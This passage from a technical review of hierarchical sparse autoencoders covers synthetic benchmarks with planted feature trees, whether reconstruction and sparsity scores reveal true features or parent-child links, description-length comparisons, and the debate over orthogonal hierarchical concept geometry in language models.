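The scores followed the same trends with CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4. Grandien and colleagues conclude that good hierarchies are hard to learn more because of SAE training than because of the representations. When they replaced weighted coverage with masked cosine similarity, the graphs changed and their activation scores got worse, but the types of SAE still compared in much the same way.

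This is some evidence that the method shapes how parents and children fire, but it isn't evidence that the concepts come from the method, because the scores don't measure which latent is under which. Two networks could have the same average scores but different families, and the "pool" family in CLIP suggests that the content depends on the network. The sizes of the inferred graphs also differed between networks. The sizes were stable across three seeds, but the links may have differed.

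None of the three studies ran its full analysis on a network with random weights or on data without a hierarchy, either of which would provide a useful null comparison. Grandien and colleagues come closest, reporting chance values for several scores. *HiPACE* (2026), which studies decoder directions in SAEs for Pythia, a family of small language models, goes further. It repeats its analysis with randomized siblings and reports that its two main correlations fall outside the range that the random families produce. A similar control for the links in the Luo HSAE or a Tree SAE would shuffle the children among parents and measure how much the language model's verdicts or the probe scores worsen.

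Grandien and colleagues favor combining the two approaches by fixing the top levels of the hierarchy during training, with clear rules for when a parent fires, and leaving the lower levels to be discovered. Their deepest graph partly supports this division, since its top-level latents rarely fired together with their children, while lower-level latents did so without such rules. Fixing the top levels could also preserve the parent latents that flat training tends to lose. But researchers would have to decide how many general concepts there are, and perhaps which ones, so the top levels would reveal little about the network.

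They also suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent parents might be more useful than a sparser one without them, and that future designs could train directly on their requirements. An SAE trained that way would score well on the seven measures for the same reason the Luo HSAE has a low Hamming distance. Testing it would require a measure not used in its training.

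## Tests on synthetic activations with a planted hierarchy

Nobody has a list of a real network's features, so a researcher who finds a "dog" feature under an "animal" feature can't check the link against a known answer. With synthetic activations, the researcher chooses the features and their tree, generates activation vectors from them, trains an SAE on the vectors alone, and compares the result with the original tree.

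### A small generator

Four features are enough to show how this works:

1. **Directions.** "Animal", "dog", "cat" and "comma" each get a unit vector, and all four vectors are at right angles.
2. **Firing probabilities.** "Animal" fires on 30% of samples and "comma" on 20%, independently.
3. **Parent rule and exclusive siblings.** Whenever "animal" fires, the generator picks "dog", "cat" or neither, with equal chances. Each child therefore fires on 10% of samples, never without "animal" and never with its sibling.
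4. **Sum.** Each active feature gets a strength, here always 1, and the generator adds up the active directions to make one activation vector.

A faithful flat dictionary has four latents ("animal", "dog", "cat" and "comma") and an L0 of 0.7. When "dog" fires, "animal" also fires 100% of the time, while "comma" fires 20% of the time, which is its base rate. A method that infers links from this coverage should return two links, from "dog" and "cat" to "animal". An absorbing dictionary has an L0 of 0.5 because its merged "dog" and "cat" latents fire without "animal". The coverage of "dog" and "cat" by "animal" is then 0%, so the inferred tree is empty.

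The correct output differs by design, and so does the likely mistake:

| Method | Correct output | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Flat SAE, links inferred from coverage | Four latents and two links | Absorption, which leaves no links |
| Matryoshka SAE | "Animal" in an earlier prefix than "dog" and "cat" | An "animal" latent that contains some "dog" and "cat" |
| MP-SAE | "Animal" and "dog" as separate picks on a dog sample | One pick of a merged latent |
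| Tree SAE | "Dog" and "cat" gated by "animal", "comma" at the root | "Dog" gated by an unrelated latent that happens to be on |
| Muchane H-SAE | "Dog" and "cat" as sublatents of "animal" | Strongly active sublatents under "comma", which has no children |
| Luo HSAE | "Dog", "cat" and "other animal" under "animal" | Near-copies of the parent as children |

### Two toy experiments with opposed verdicts

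Bussmann and colleagues used a generator of this kind, with 20 features in 20 dimensions and an average of 1.23 active features per sample. They trained a flat SAE and a Matryoshka SAE with 20 latents each, the same as the number of features. For the Matryoshka SAE, they drew ten random prefix lengths for every batch.

In the flat SAE, parent latents stopped firing whenever a child latent fired, and parent and child latents had similar directions. In the Matryoshka SAE, parent latents kept firing alongside their children, and each latent pointed almost exactly along one planted feature. The evidence is a set of heatmaps from one SAE of each type.

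*From Flat to Hierarchical* adapts the same code and reaches a less favorable conclusion about Matryoshka SAEs. Its tree has 11 top-level features, three of which have three children each. Those three each fire on 20% of samples, and the other eight each fire on 5%. They are mutually exclusive, so every sample contains exactly one top-level feature. A child fires alongside it 36% of the time. Activation strengths have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The experiment also varies the cosine similarity between siblings' directions from 0 to 0.9.

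Two error scores compared the learned directions with the planted ones. One measured how far the similarities within a level were from their planted values. The other measured similarity between levels, which should be zero. Over ten runs per setting:

- Flat SAEs (one with an L1 penalty and one BatchTopK) absorbed parents at every setting, though they kept some of the similarity among siblings.
- Matryoshka SAEs avoided absorption in some runs and failed in others. Where they succeeded, they pushed siblings' directions apart, giving them negative similarities that the data didn't have.
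- MP-SAEs recovered the dictionary exactly at similarities of 0 and 0.3, and partly at 0.6. At 0.9 every type did badly, and the MP-SAE kept the levels apart but picked one child per parent to stand for all three.

In both studies, the Matryoshka loss can prevent absorption and flat training doesn't. The results differ on how reliably the loss prevents it and on what happens to the siblings. Training time may explain some of the difference, since Bussmann and colleagues trained for 40,000 steps and the later experiment ran for 15,000. But in the runs that otherwise succeeded, the siblings were pushed apart, which looks more like an effect of the loss than of stopping early.

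The second experiment also suited the MP-SAE particularly well. Its data had levels at exact right angles, the arrangement that motivated the MP-SAE's design. The other SAEs had to meet a target L0 of 1.36, while the MP-SAE could keep picking latents until the remainder had a length below 0.05. This stopping rule probably helped prevent absorption. If "animal" has strength 1.75 and "dog" 1.25, a merged latent with equal parts of both leaves a remainder of length 0.35, which is above the threshold, so the encoder has to pick another latent.

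### SynthSAEBench

Twenty features in 20 dimensions involve no superposition, but a real network presumably has far more features than dimensions. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a generator with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The average feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbor. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap by the same amount in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

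The hierarchy has 128 trees, each with three levels below the root. Each parent has four children, so a tree contains $1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85$ features and the whole hierarchy contains 10,880. The other 5,504 features belong to no tree. Siblings are mutually exclusive, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. The generator also adds weak random correlations among all features. On average, 34 features are active per sample.

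The parent rule and the exclusion rule both make children rarer than intended, so the generator raises their initial probabilities. If it drew "dog" and "cat" independently, each with a chance of 1/3 when "animal" fires, and dropped one at random when both came up, each would appear in 8.3% of samples instead of the intended 10%. The correction raises the chance to 0.44, which gives 10.4%.

The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models very likely have fewer latents than the model has features. Two scores compare them with the planted features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairs that maximize total similarity, and averages over them:

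$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{paired}} \lvert w_j^{\top} d_i \rvert,$$

where $L$ is the number of latents, $N$ the number of features, $w_j$ a decoder direction and $d_i$ a planted direction. The other score takes the feature closest to each latent and computes an F1 score for whether the two fire on the same samples. A dictionary made of the 4,096 most frequent features, with their true activations, would score 1 on both.

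Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds each. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and the best F1, which peaked at about 0.88, but they reconstructed the activations poorly. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs were in the middle, with similar results. MP-SAEs explained the most variance but had poor MCC and F1. Linear probes trained on labels averaged an F1 of 0.974, well above any of the SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports MCC values between 0.56 and 0.79 for 35 SAEs of the same five types.

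To find out why MP-SAEs reconstruct so well, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which makes the features overlap more. As overlap grew, the other SAEs explained less variance, while MP-SAEs explained more but scored lower on MCC and F1. An encoder that repeatedly picks the latent that best matches the part of the activation not yet reconstructed can nearly always find one that overlaps with it by chance. This improves the reconstruction without identifying a feature. It also explains why the MP-SAE succeeded in the toy experiment, where there were as many dimensions as features and chance overlap was not an issue.

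The planted hierarchy fits the Matryoshka loss unusually well, which qualifies the Matryoshka result. The generator assigns firing rates level by level, so the 128 roots are also the 128 most frequent features, and the smallest Matryoshka prefix had exactly 128 latents. In a real network, general concepts can be rare, and nobody knows how many top-level concepts there are. The Matryoshka SAE also did best on deeper trees, with six levels below the root and two children per parent, but these also had 128 roots.

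Korznikov and colleagues got the opposite ranking on the same benchmark. They measured the average similarity between each true feature and its closest match in the dictionary, without requiring pairs to be one to one:

| Type of SAE | Recovery at $k = 20$ | Recovery at $k = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

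Part of the conflict is only apparent, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not report on plain TopK SAEs. But the two studies also disagree on whether Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK and JumpReLU. They used different scores and training settings. Korznikov and colleagues reused settings from another experiment, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned theirs to the benchmark and gave the Matryoshka SAE a separate loss for reviving dead latents in each prefix. That loss made a large difference at low L0. The Matryoshka SAE's advantage on planted trees therefore seems to depend on careful training.

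### Nested pairs and near-perfect reconstruction

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested the simplest possible hierarchy, pairs with one parent and one child. The generator has 256 features, grouped into 128 candidate pairs, in 64 dimensions. The nesting fraction, from 0 to 1, sets the share of pairs that are nested, meaning that the child never fires without its parent. The SAEs are flat, with an L1 penalty and 128, 256 or 512 latents.

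The study set strict definitions in advance. An SAE recovers the dictionary if every feature has its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. It merges two features if a latent is very nearly a mixture of both. In theory, an SAE should merge nested features, because the best possible sparse code for a single nested pair uses one direction for the parent and another for the parent and child together, as in absorption.

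None of the 200 runs under the full protocol produced a recovery or a merge. Neither did another 3,300 runs with a faster and more common way of training, although a third of those 3,300 had too few latents for recovery to be possible. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but a typical feature's best match had a similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7. The average share of features with a matching latent was at most 4.6% in every setting. Training twice as long made no difference in the setting tested.

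Nesting also made little difference to the results. In the larger set of runs, the best share of matched features was 4.6% with no nested pairs and 4.5% with every pair nested. Nested children also fire much less often, on 1 sample in 1,024 instead of 1 in 32, so the comparison changes two things at once and isn't good evidence that hierarchy is harmless.

More importantly, these SAEs were not sparse. In one typical setting, about 6 features were active per sample, but 115 of the 256 latents were active. Absorption distorts latents that otherwise correspond to features, and there were few such latents here. Plascencia argues that hierarchical designs would have little to organize in this regime for the same reason. Neither those designs nor the sparsity rules used in newer SAEs have been tested on this generator. The low dimension may also contribute to the problem, since random directions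 overlap about three and a half times as much in 64 dimensions as in 768.

### Recovering features and recovering links

All of these experiments score features, but none scores the parent-child links that make a hierarchy. MCC and F1 treat every latent separately, so shuffling the recorded parents of all the latents in a finished dictionary would leave both scores unchanged. The between-level error in *From Flat to Hierarchical* comes closer, but it only measures whether levels are orthogonal, and they would be equally orthogonal if "dog" were recorded as a child of "comma". Bussmann and colleagues' heatmaps do show parents firing along with their own children, as a link would require, but readers have to judge this by eye.

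Scoring links would be straightforward with a planted tree. A researcher would match each latent to a feature, translate the links between latents into links between features, and compute the share of planted links that the method found and the share of returned links that were planted. SynthSAEBench has 10,752 planted links, of which 3,968 connect two of the 4,096 most frequent features. A leaf has three ancestors, all of which cover it completely, so the score should distinguish a link to the true parent from one to a grandparent.

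An SAE can recover features well and still miss the links between them. Suppose the "dog" latent is perfect, and the "animal" latent never fires wrongly but misses 12% of the samples that contain an animal, spread evenly across the kinds of animal. The "animal" latent would still have a good F1, about 0.94. But it would fire on only 88% of the "dog" samples, just below the 0.9 threshold that Grandien and colleagues used, so it would lose its link to "dog", and to "cat" and all its other children in the same way. The ranking of SAEs by feature recovery could therefore differ a good deal from their ranking by links.

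Conversely, a latent whose direction is only roughly right may still fire on the right samples, and coverage would then give it the correct parent.

### The missing control

A planted tree tests whether a method finds a hierarchy that exists. Measuring how often the method finds a hierarchy where none exists requires a null comparison on data in which features are correlated but none implies another, so that every link in the output is false.

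None of the studies covered here does this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the strength of correlations and the depth of the trees but always kept the trees. Plascencia's runs without nesting have no hierarchy, but their features are independent, which makes the test too easy. Nobody looked for links in those runs, either. Hindupur and colleagues used separate clusters with no hierarchy, and some encoders grouped them in ways that resembled one, but that experiment compared encoders, not ways of building a tree.

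A full test would have four cells:

| | Imposed hierarchy | Inferred hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| **Tree in the data** | Share of planted links found, and share of links that are planted | The same two shares |
| **Correlation without a tree** | Number of latents left without a parent, and how well linked latents still match the features' firing | Number of links returned, all of them false |

Both rows should use the same directions and firing rates, so that only the parent rule changes. In the small generator, "animal" could still fire on 30% of samples and "dog" on 10%, but "animal" would fire on only 60% of the dog samples. The two would still be clearly correlated, since 60% is twice the base rate of "animal", but 4% of all samples would contain a dog and no animal.

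With a faithful flat dictionary, coverage would be 60%, and a threshold of 0.9 would correctly return no link. But if feature hedging causes the "animal" latent to pick up some of the "dog" direction, that latent may fire weakly on inputs that contain the "dog" feature but not the "animal" feature. Coverage could then climb toward 100%, and the method would return a parent link that isn't in the data. Since hedging gets worse in small dictionaries, the first prefix of a Matryoshka SAE would be an obvious place to look for these false links.

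Imposed designs that fix the number of links in advance need a different measure. If a Tree SAE placed "dog" under "animal" here, the gate would make either the "dog" latent fail to fire on 40% of dogs or the "animal" latent fire where the planted "animal" feature is absent. Either error would lower the F1 score against the planted features. A Tree SAE could avoid both by moving "dog" to the root.

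Comparing the two rows in each column matters more than any single cell. If a method returned 1,000 links with a tree in the data and 900 without one, most of its output would not depend on the tree, even if many of the 1,000 were correct. The thresholds would have to be the same in both rows, or a researcher could tune them until the second row showed few links.

### What carries over to real networks

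Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their benchmark as a lower bound. It gives SAEs the conditions they were designed for, with every feature a fixed direction, so a type of SAE that fails there should be unlikely to succeed on a language model. This argument works best for faults common to all SAEs. The gap between an F1 of 0.88 and one of 0.974, for instance, can't be due to curved features, because the generator has none.

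Synthetic tests work less well for ranking designs, because a generator can leave out the structure a design was built to handle. SynthSAEBench gives sibling features nearly orthogonal directions. The MP-SAE was meant for siblings that overlap, so its poor scores are weak evidence of how it would do on those. However, it would presumably still fit chance overlap in any crowded space.

The generators' most relevant assumption for hierarchy is strict implication, meaning that a child never fires without its parent. They also give every child one parent and usually make siblings mutually exclusive. Text can break all of these rules. For example, a passage that mentions both a dog and a cat can activate two siblings at once. Testing on strict trees makes hard gates look harmless and coverage look reliable. A generator in which children appeared without their parents 5% or 10% of the time, or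 had two parents, would be a harder test for both approaches. It would require only small changes to the existing code.

The 4,096 most frequent features in SynthSAEBench all belong to trees, and the unrelated features are all rarer. An SAE of the recommended width therefore uses most of its latents for features in trees, which hides any tendency to attach a common but unrelated feature to a tree.

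The best argument that the results transfer to real models is that the benchmark reproduces patterns seen in them. Matryoshka SAEs also did well on SAEBench, a standard suite of tests on language models, despite their weaker reconstruction. But Chanin has since used the SAEs trained on synthetic activations to check the suite, and two of its tests did badly. One measures how well an SAE isolates a single concept, and at its usual setting its scores had a correlation of −0.03 with MCC. The other measures how well switching off latents removes a misleading concept. Its correlation with MCC was 0.65 with 10 latents switched off and −0.64 with 500. Even at 10, it ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

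Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAEs had some of their clearest leads on these two tests, so part of the agreement between synthetic and real results depends on weak measures. Results on the two tests also conflicted about how to weight Matryoshka prefixes, possibly because of the tests' unreliability. Sparse probing, which checks whether a few latents can replace a classifier, did better in the audit, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.87 on features that the SAE could be expected to have learned. The audit didn't cover the first-letter absorption test, where the Matryoshka SAE's lead was also large.

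Conclusions from synthetic data can depend on settings that nobody knows how to choose. Across four versions of the generator, with different firing rates and strengths, the correlation between the misleading-concept test and MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, though three of the versions had only five trained SAEs each. Flat SAEs with an L1 penalty are usually among the weaker types, but they had the best MCC of all when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature strengths vary widely. Synthetic data can't show whether a real network's features vary that much.

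## What reconstruction and sparsity can decide

Nobody can count how many true features an SAE has recovered from a real network, so researchers usually compare dictionaries by reconstruction and sparsity (L0). They need both figures because reconstruction generally improves as L0 rises. The frontier is the best reconstruction any of the dictionaries reaches at each L0.

One measure of reconstruction is variance explained,

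$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation vector. It is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a copy no better than the average. The other measure is prediction loss. Researchers put the copy in place of the original activation, run the rest of the network, and see how much worse it predicts the next token.

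A dictionary with a built-in tree can stay on the frontier even if the tree doesn't match the network, because a wrong tree doesn't always block latents that the SAE needs. Suppose a flat dictionary has one latent that fires on every token. If we make it the parent of all the others, its gate never closes, so reconstruction and L0 stay exactly the same even though the tree has no meaning.

A flat dictionary with the same decoder directions as a gated one can use every combination of latents that the gate allows, as well as others. With an ideal choice of latents, it therefore reconstructs at least as well as the gated dictionary at the same L0. If the gated dictionary does better in practice, the reason must be the training, the encoder or how the researchers counted latents.

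### A tree at almost no cost

Luo and colleagues compared the four levels of the Luo HSAE with separately trained flat SAEs of the same sizes, all with an L0 close to 50. Higher absorption scores mean less absorption.

| Latents | Variance explained, Luo HSAE / flat | Absorption score, Luo HSAE / flat |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.612 / 0.613 | 0.983 / 0.988 |
| 4,096 | 0.651 / 0.651 | 0.981 / 0.974 |
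| 8,192 | 0.685 / 0.684 | 0.951 / 0.901 |
| 16,384 | 0.710 / 0.712 | 0.922 / 0.844 |

At the largest size, the two dictionaries have practically the same reconstruction quality and L0, but the flat one's absorption score is twice as far from perfect. On other benchmarks at that size, the Luo HSAE did slightly better at interpretability and sparse probing and slightly worse at removing misleading concepts and editing single facts.

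Reconstruction suffered little partly because of the study's design. Luo and colleagues chose the strength of the parent–child penalty to balance alignment against reconstruction, so they would have excluded a penalty that badly damaged reconstruction. They also scored each level as an independent SAE, without using the links between levels. The result therefore shows that training toward a tree did little harm to the latents, but not that the tree helps to describe an activation. Reading parents and children together requires two levels, or about 100 active latents, and gives no better reconstruction than the finer level alone.

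### Other designs

Results for the other hierarchical designs point in different directions:

- **Matryoshka SAEs** reconstruct slightly worse than flat ones, as Bussmann and colleagues expected from a loss that discourages absorption. At higher values of L0, however, the prediction loss was about the same as for flat BatchTopK SAEs. They suggest that the Matryoshka latents capture more of what the network uses, though differences between good copies may also just shrink as L0 grows.
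- **The Muchane H-SAE** reconstructed better than flat TopK SAEs on both measures. One version equalled a flat SAE that needed four times as much computation.
- **Tree SAEs** reconstructed better than flat TopK and Matryoshka SAEs in the tests that Cao and colleagues ran on GPT-2 Small.
- **MP-SAEs** reconstructed best of all in the same tests, but did worse than flat TopK SAEs on absorption and splitting.

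The same design thus had the best reconstruction and the worst absorption, much as MP-SAEs explained the most variance on SynthSAEBench but matched the planted features poorly. Muchane and colleagues warn that better reconstruction may mean little, since many changes to an SAE improve it at the expense of interpretability. They argue that their gate limits this risk because a sublatent can fire only when its parent does.

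The Tree SAE's lead also comes partly from relaxing the tree constraint. Cao and colleagues report that moving dead latents to the root halfway through training improves reconstruction.

### What to hold equal

A fair comparison requires the same L0, but researchers can count L0 in more than one way. Cao and colleagues count both parents and children, so a Tree SAE's L0 covers all its layers. In the Muchane H-SAE, 32 top-level latents fire and each activates one sublatent, so 64 units contribute to the reconstruction, compared with 32 in the flat SAEs it outperformed.

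Size is just as ambiguous. Take a Muchane H-SAE with 16,384 top-level latents, each with 16 sublatents and a four-dimensional subspace, on the 2,304-dimensional activations of Gemma 2 2B. The flat SAE to compare it with depends on what the researcher matches:

| Quantity held equal | Latents in the flat SAE |
|---|---|
| Computation per token | about 16,600 |
| Number of parameters | about 82,000 |
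| Total number of latents and sublatents | about 279,000 |

The sublatents add little computation, but the small SAEs and their matrices give the design about five times as many parameters as a flat SAE with 16,384 latents. A lead over the first flat SAE in the table could come from the extra parameters rather than the hierarchy.

### Counting bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a common unit for these costs. They treat an SAE as a way to send activations to another person. The sender transmits the active latents and their strengths for each token, and transmits the decoder once so that the recipient can rebuild the activations. The description length is the total number of bits. Leaving out the decoder, whose cost becomes small per token in a large dataset, a token needs at most about

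$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits, where $B$ is the number of bits for each strength and $D$ is the number of latents. Identifying one latent out of $D$ takes $\log_2 D$ bits.

For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength, describing one activation vector takes 1,405 bits. Sending its 768 values directly at the same precision would take 5,376 bits, though the SAE's reconstruction loses 7% of the variance. A dictionary with one latent for every possible 128-token text would have an L0 of 1, but identifying the latent would take about 2,000 bits, so a lower L0 doesn't always mean a shorter description. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this dictionary, apparently because they multiplied by 7 where their formula adds it.)

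Using bits as the unit settles how to count the Muchane H-SAE's sublatents. Identifying a top-level latent takes 14 bits, but identifying a sublatent takes only 4 because its parent is already known. With 32 active latents at each level and 7 bits for each strength, the total is $32 \times 21 + 32 \times 11 = 1{,}024$ bits. A flat SAE with 16,384 latents uses the same number of bits at an L0 of about 49, so a comparison with a flat SAE favors the H-SAE if the flat SAE's L0 is 32 and favors the flat SAE if it is 64.

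Description length also changes the verdict on absorption. Take the earlier example, with a parent feature on 30% of tokens and its child on 10%, always at full strength. If a latent fires with probability $p$, stating whether it is active takes an average of

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. In a tree, the sender can skip the child whenever the parent is inactive.

| Dictionary and code | L0 | Bits per token |
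|---|---|---|
| Faithful, each latent coded separately | 0.4 | $H(0.3) + H(0.1) = 1.35$ |
| Absorbing, each latent coded separately | 0.3 | $H(0.2) + H(0.1) = 1.19$ |
| Faithful, child coded only when the parent is active | 0.4 | $H(0.3) + 0.3\,H(1/3) = 1.16$ |

The absorbing dictionary has the lower L0, and it also takes fewer bits when the sender codes each latent separately. Using the tree reverses the order, because the other dictionary then needs only 1.16 bits. But the absorbing dictionary would also need only 1.16 bits with a code that used the fact that its two latents never fire together. Both dictionaries distinguish the same three kinds of token, so comparing their shortest descriptions can't show which directions the network has.

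Compounds such as "blue square" are easier to reject. If "blue" and "square" each occur independently on 10% of inputs, adding a separate latent for the combination lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 but raises the description length from 0.938 to 0.954 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that the compound becomes worthwhile when the two features are strongly correlated.

They also tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with the same reconstruction error. The sparsest SAE had latents that resembled whole digits, and the densest had latents for small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that several digits share.

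Describing the tree also takes bits, since the recipient needs to know each child's parent. In a two-layer Tree SAE, this takes about 12.6 bits for each of 18,432 children, or 232,000 bits in total. Spread over the 500 million training tokens, that is less than a thousandth of a bit per token, so a link that captures almost any regularity in firing saves more bits than it adds. Even a false link, such as "leash" under "dog", would shorten the description if the two always appeared together.

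### Good reconstruction without the true features

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good reconstruction implies correct features. They generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time and no hierarchy. The SAEs matched both numbers, with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20.

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, which Korznikov and colleagues attribute to its stricter sparsity rule.

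In a second test, some features were much more common than others. At the same L0, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%. Similar sparsity and variance explained therefore do not guarantee that SAEs recover a similar number of features.

The recovered features were mostly the common ones, because a rare feature contributes little to the total error. Suppose 20 equally strong, orthogonal features are active on an average token, and "corgi" is present on one token in 100,000. Losing "corgi" would leave about half a millionth of the variance unexplained. Many child features in a concept tree are rare, so reconstruction is especially weak evidence about the lower levels.

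Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs with random components on Gemma 2 2B. The "frozen decoder" kept random directions throughout training. The "frozen encoder" kept random encoder weights, which largely determine when each latent fires. The "soft-frozen decoder" could move its directions, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of their random starting points. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160:

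| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Probing measures how well a single latent identifies a concept. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

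Variance explained distinguished trained SAEs from random ones better than the other scores did. Across three layers of two networks, the trained SAE scored significantly higher on variance explained in all 30 comparisons, but on probing in only 21 and on editing in only 20. The soft-frozen decoder came close to the trained SAE on reconstruction, but its directions aren't entirely random, because they can still turn during training. A direction that starts at right angles to a feature can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, which is very high in 2,304 dimensions. The decoder's results therefore show that an SAE can do well with only roughly correct directions, but not that it can do well without learning any.

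### What a frontier can rule out

The fully frozen decoders show that reconstruction can reveal a bad dictionary. If imposing a tree lowered variance explained from 0.85 to 0.57 at the same number of bits, the tree would describe the activations poorly. A small drop in reconstruction, like that of the Matryoshka SAE, isn't evidence against a hierarchy, because absorption gives flat dictionaries an advantage at low L0 even when the parent features are real.

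Low explained variance also limits how much any tree can be said to cover. The largest dictionaries in Luo and colleagues' comparison leave about 29% of the variance unexplained, and this remainder could contain parent features that neither dictionary found.

A reconstruction-sparsity frontier can't show that particular links are correct unless the comparison changes only the links. A researcher could train two Tree SAEs with the same layers, L0 and number of children per parent, one with learned links and the other with fixed random links. If both reconstructed equally well, the learned links would explain none of the design's performance. If the learned links did better, they would reflect a pattern in the activations, but that pattern could still come from the text and have no role in the network's later computation.

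## Whether the geometry of features is tree-like

If a network stores "dog" as a special case of "animal", the angles and distances between its vectors should reflect this. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) works out what that geometry should look like. The Muchane H-SAE takes from this theory the idea that a child feature is its parent plus a refinement.

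### A right angle between parent and refinement

The theory covers the last step of a language model. The network turns the text so far into a context vector $\ell$ and scores each possible next token $y$ by the inner product of $\ell$ with the token's unembedding vector $g(y)$. Adding a vector $v$ to $\ell$ therefore changes the log-odds of token $y_1$ against token $y_0$ by

$$v^{\top}\big(g(y_1) - g(y_0)\big).$$

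Park and colleagues define a concept's vector by its effect. Adding the "animal" vector $v_a$ should make animal words more likely without changing anything that can vary separately, including which animal the text is about. The right angle follows in four steps:

1. Adding $v_a$ must not favor "dog" over "robin", so $v_a$ has the same inner product with every animal word. It also has the same inner product with every other word, and a suitable choice of origin makes that value zero.
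2. The same holds for the "mammal" vector $v_m$ and mammal words.
3. The difference $v_m - v_a$ then has one inner product with all mammals, another with all other animals, and zero with everything else. Adding it changes only the odds of mammals against other animals.
4. By the definition, adding $v_a$ must leave those odds alone, so the two vectors are at right angles: $v_a^{\top}(v_m - v_a) = 0$.

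The last step requires whitening, a change of coordinates that rescales the unembedding vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. Park and colleagues use it so that the same vectors can describe both contexts and tokens.

The "mammal" vector is the "animal" vector plus a refinement at right angles to it. If both parts have length 1, parent and child have a cosine similarity of 0.71, and two siblings with orthogonal refinements have 0.50. Absorption produces the same values in a flat dictionary, so the angles alone aren't enough to tell whether a latent has absorbed its parent or correctly represents the whole concept. Park and colleagues expect SAEs to have trouble separating such overlapping vectors and recommend describing a concept by its refinements instead.

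The theory also covers the values of a category, such as "mammal", "bird" and "fish". If their three vectors lay on one line, moving along it could not make "fish" more likely without changing the ratio of "mammal" to "bird". So if a network can set the three probabilities freely, the vectors must form a triangle. In general, the vectors for $k$ values form a simplex, which is a triangle for three values and a tetrahedron for four.

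Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 2B with concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They used 593 noun concepts, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, and estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words. Under the theory, a word should score 1 on its concept's vector. The remaining words scored close to 1, while random words scored close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, the remaining words also scored close to 0. The cosine similarity between a parent's vector and its child's refinement was close to 0, as predicted. Results on Llama 3 8B were similar.

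Park and colleagues also added the vector that leads from "plant" to "animal" to context vectors. The log-odds of animal words against plant words rose by 5.1 on average, while those of reptile words against mammal words changed by only −0.06. But the second change had a standard deviation of 1.2, so the odds for individual word pairs often shifted by a factor of three. They point out that the change doesn't depend on the context. It is the inner product in the formula above, so this experiment measures the geometry again and doesn't test what the network computes.

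The whitening method works only at the final layer. Most SAEs are trained on earlier layers, whose geometry Park and colleagues leave as an open question.

### Made-up concepts and the reply

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* calls these results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". One of its arguments uses six tokens, a to f, whose vectors whitening has made exactly orthogonal. Say that a, b and c are "bleggs", a meaningless category. With vectors of length 1, the "blegg" vector by Park and colleagues' definition is the average $v = (a+b+c)/3$. For the child category that contains only a,

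$$v^{\top}(a - v) = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.$$

The right angle appears even though the hierarchy is arbitrary. (The post itself uses the sum of the three vectors, for which this relation fails.) Gemma has about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors orthogonal, but two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* also reports that five categories, each containing about 100 unrelated objects, produced much the same plots as the animals did, and that an untrained unembedding matrix did too. The simplices are even less informative, because a few random vectors in a high-dimensional space almost always form a simplex.

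Kiho Park replied to an earlier version of the criticism. He agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, but he rejected one of the counterexamples, in which "joy" appeared to be at right angles to "sadness". The critics had plotted the words for joy without estimating a vector for it. When he estimated both vectors, "sadness" had a cosine similarity of 0.22 with "joy" and 0.68 with the difference between the two, so the pair failed the test. The revised paper added these baselines:

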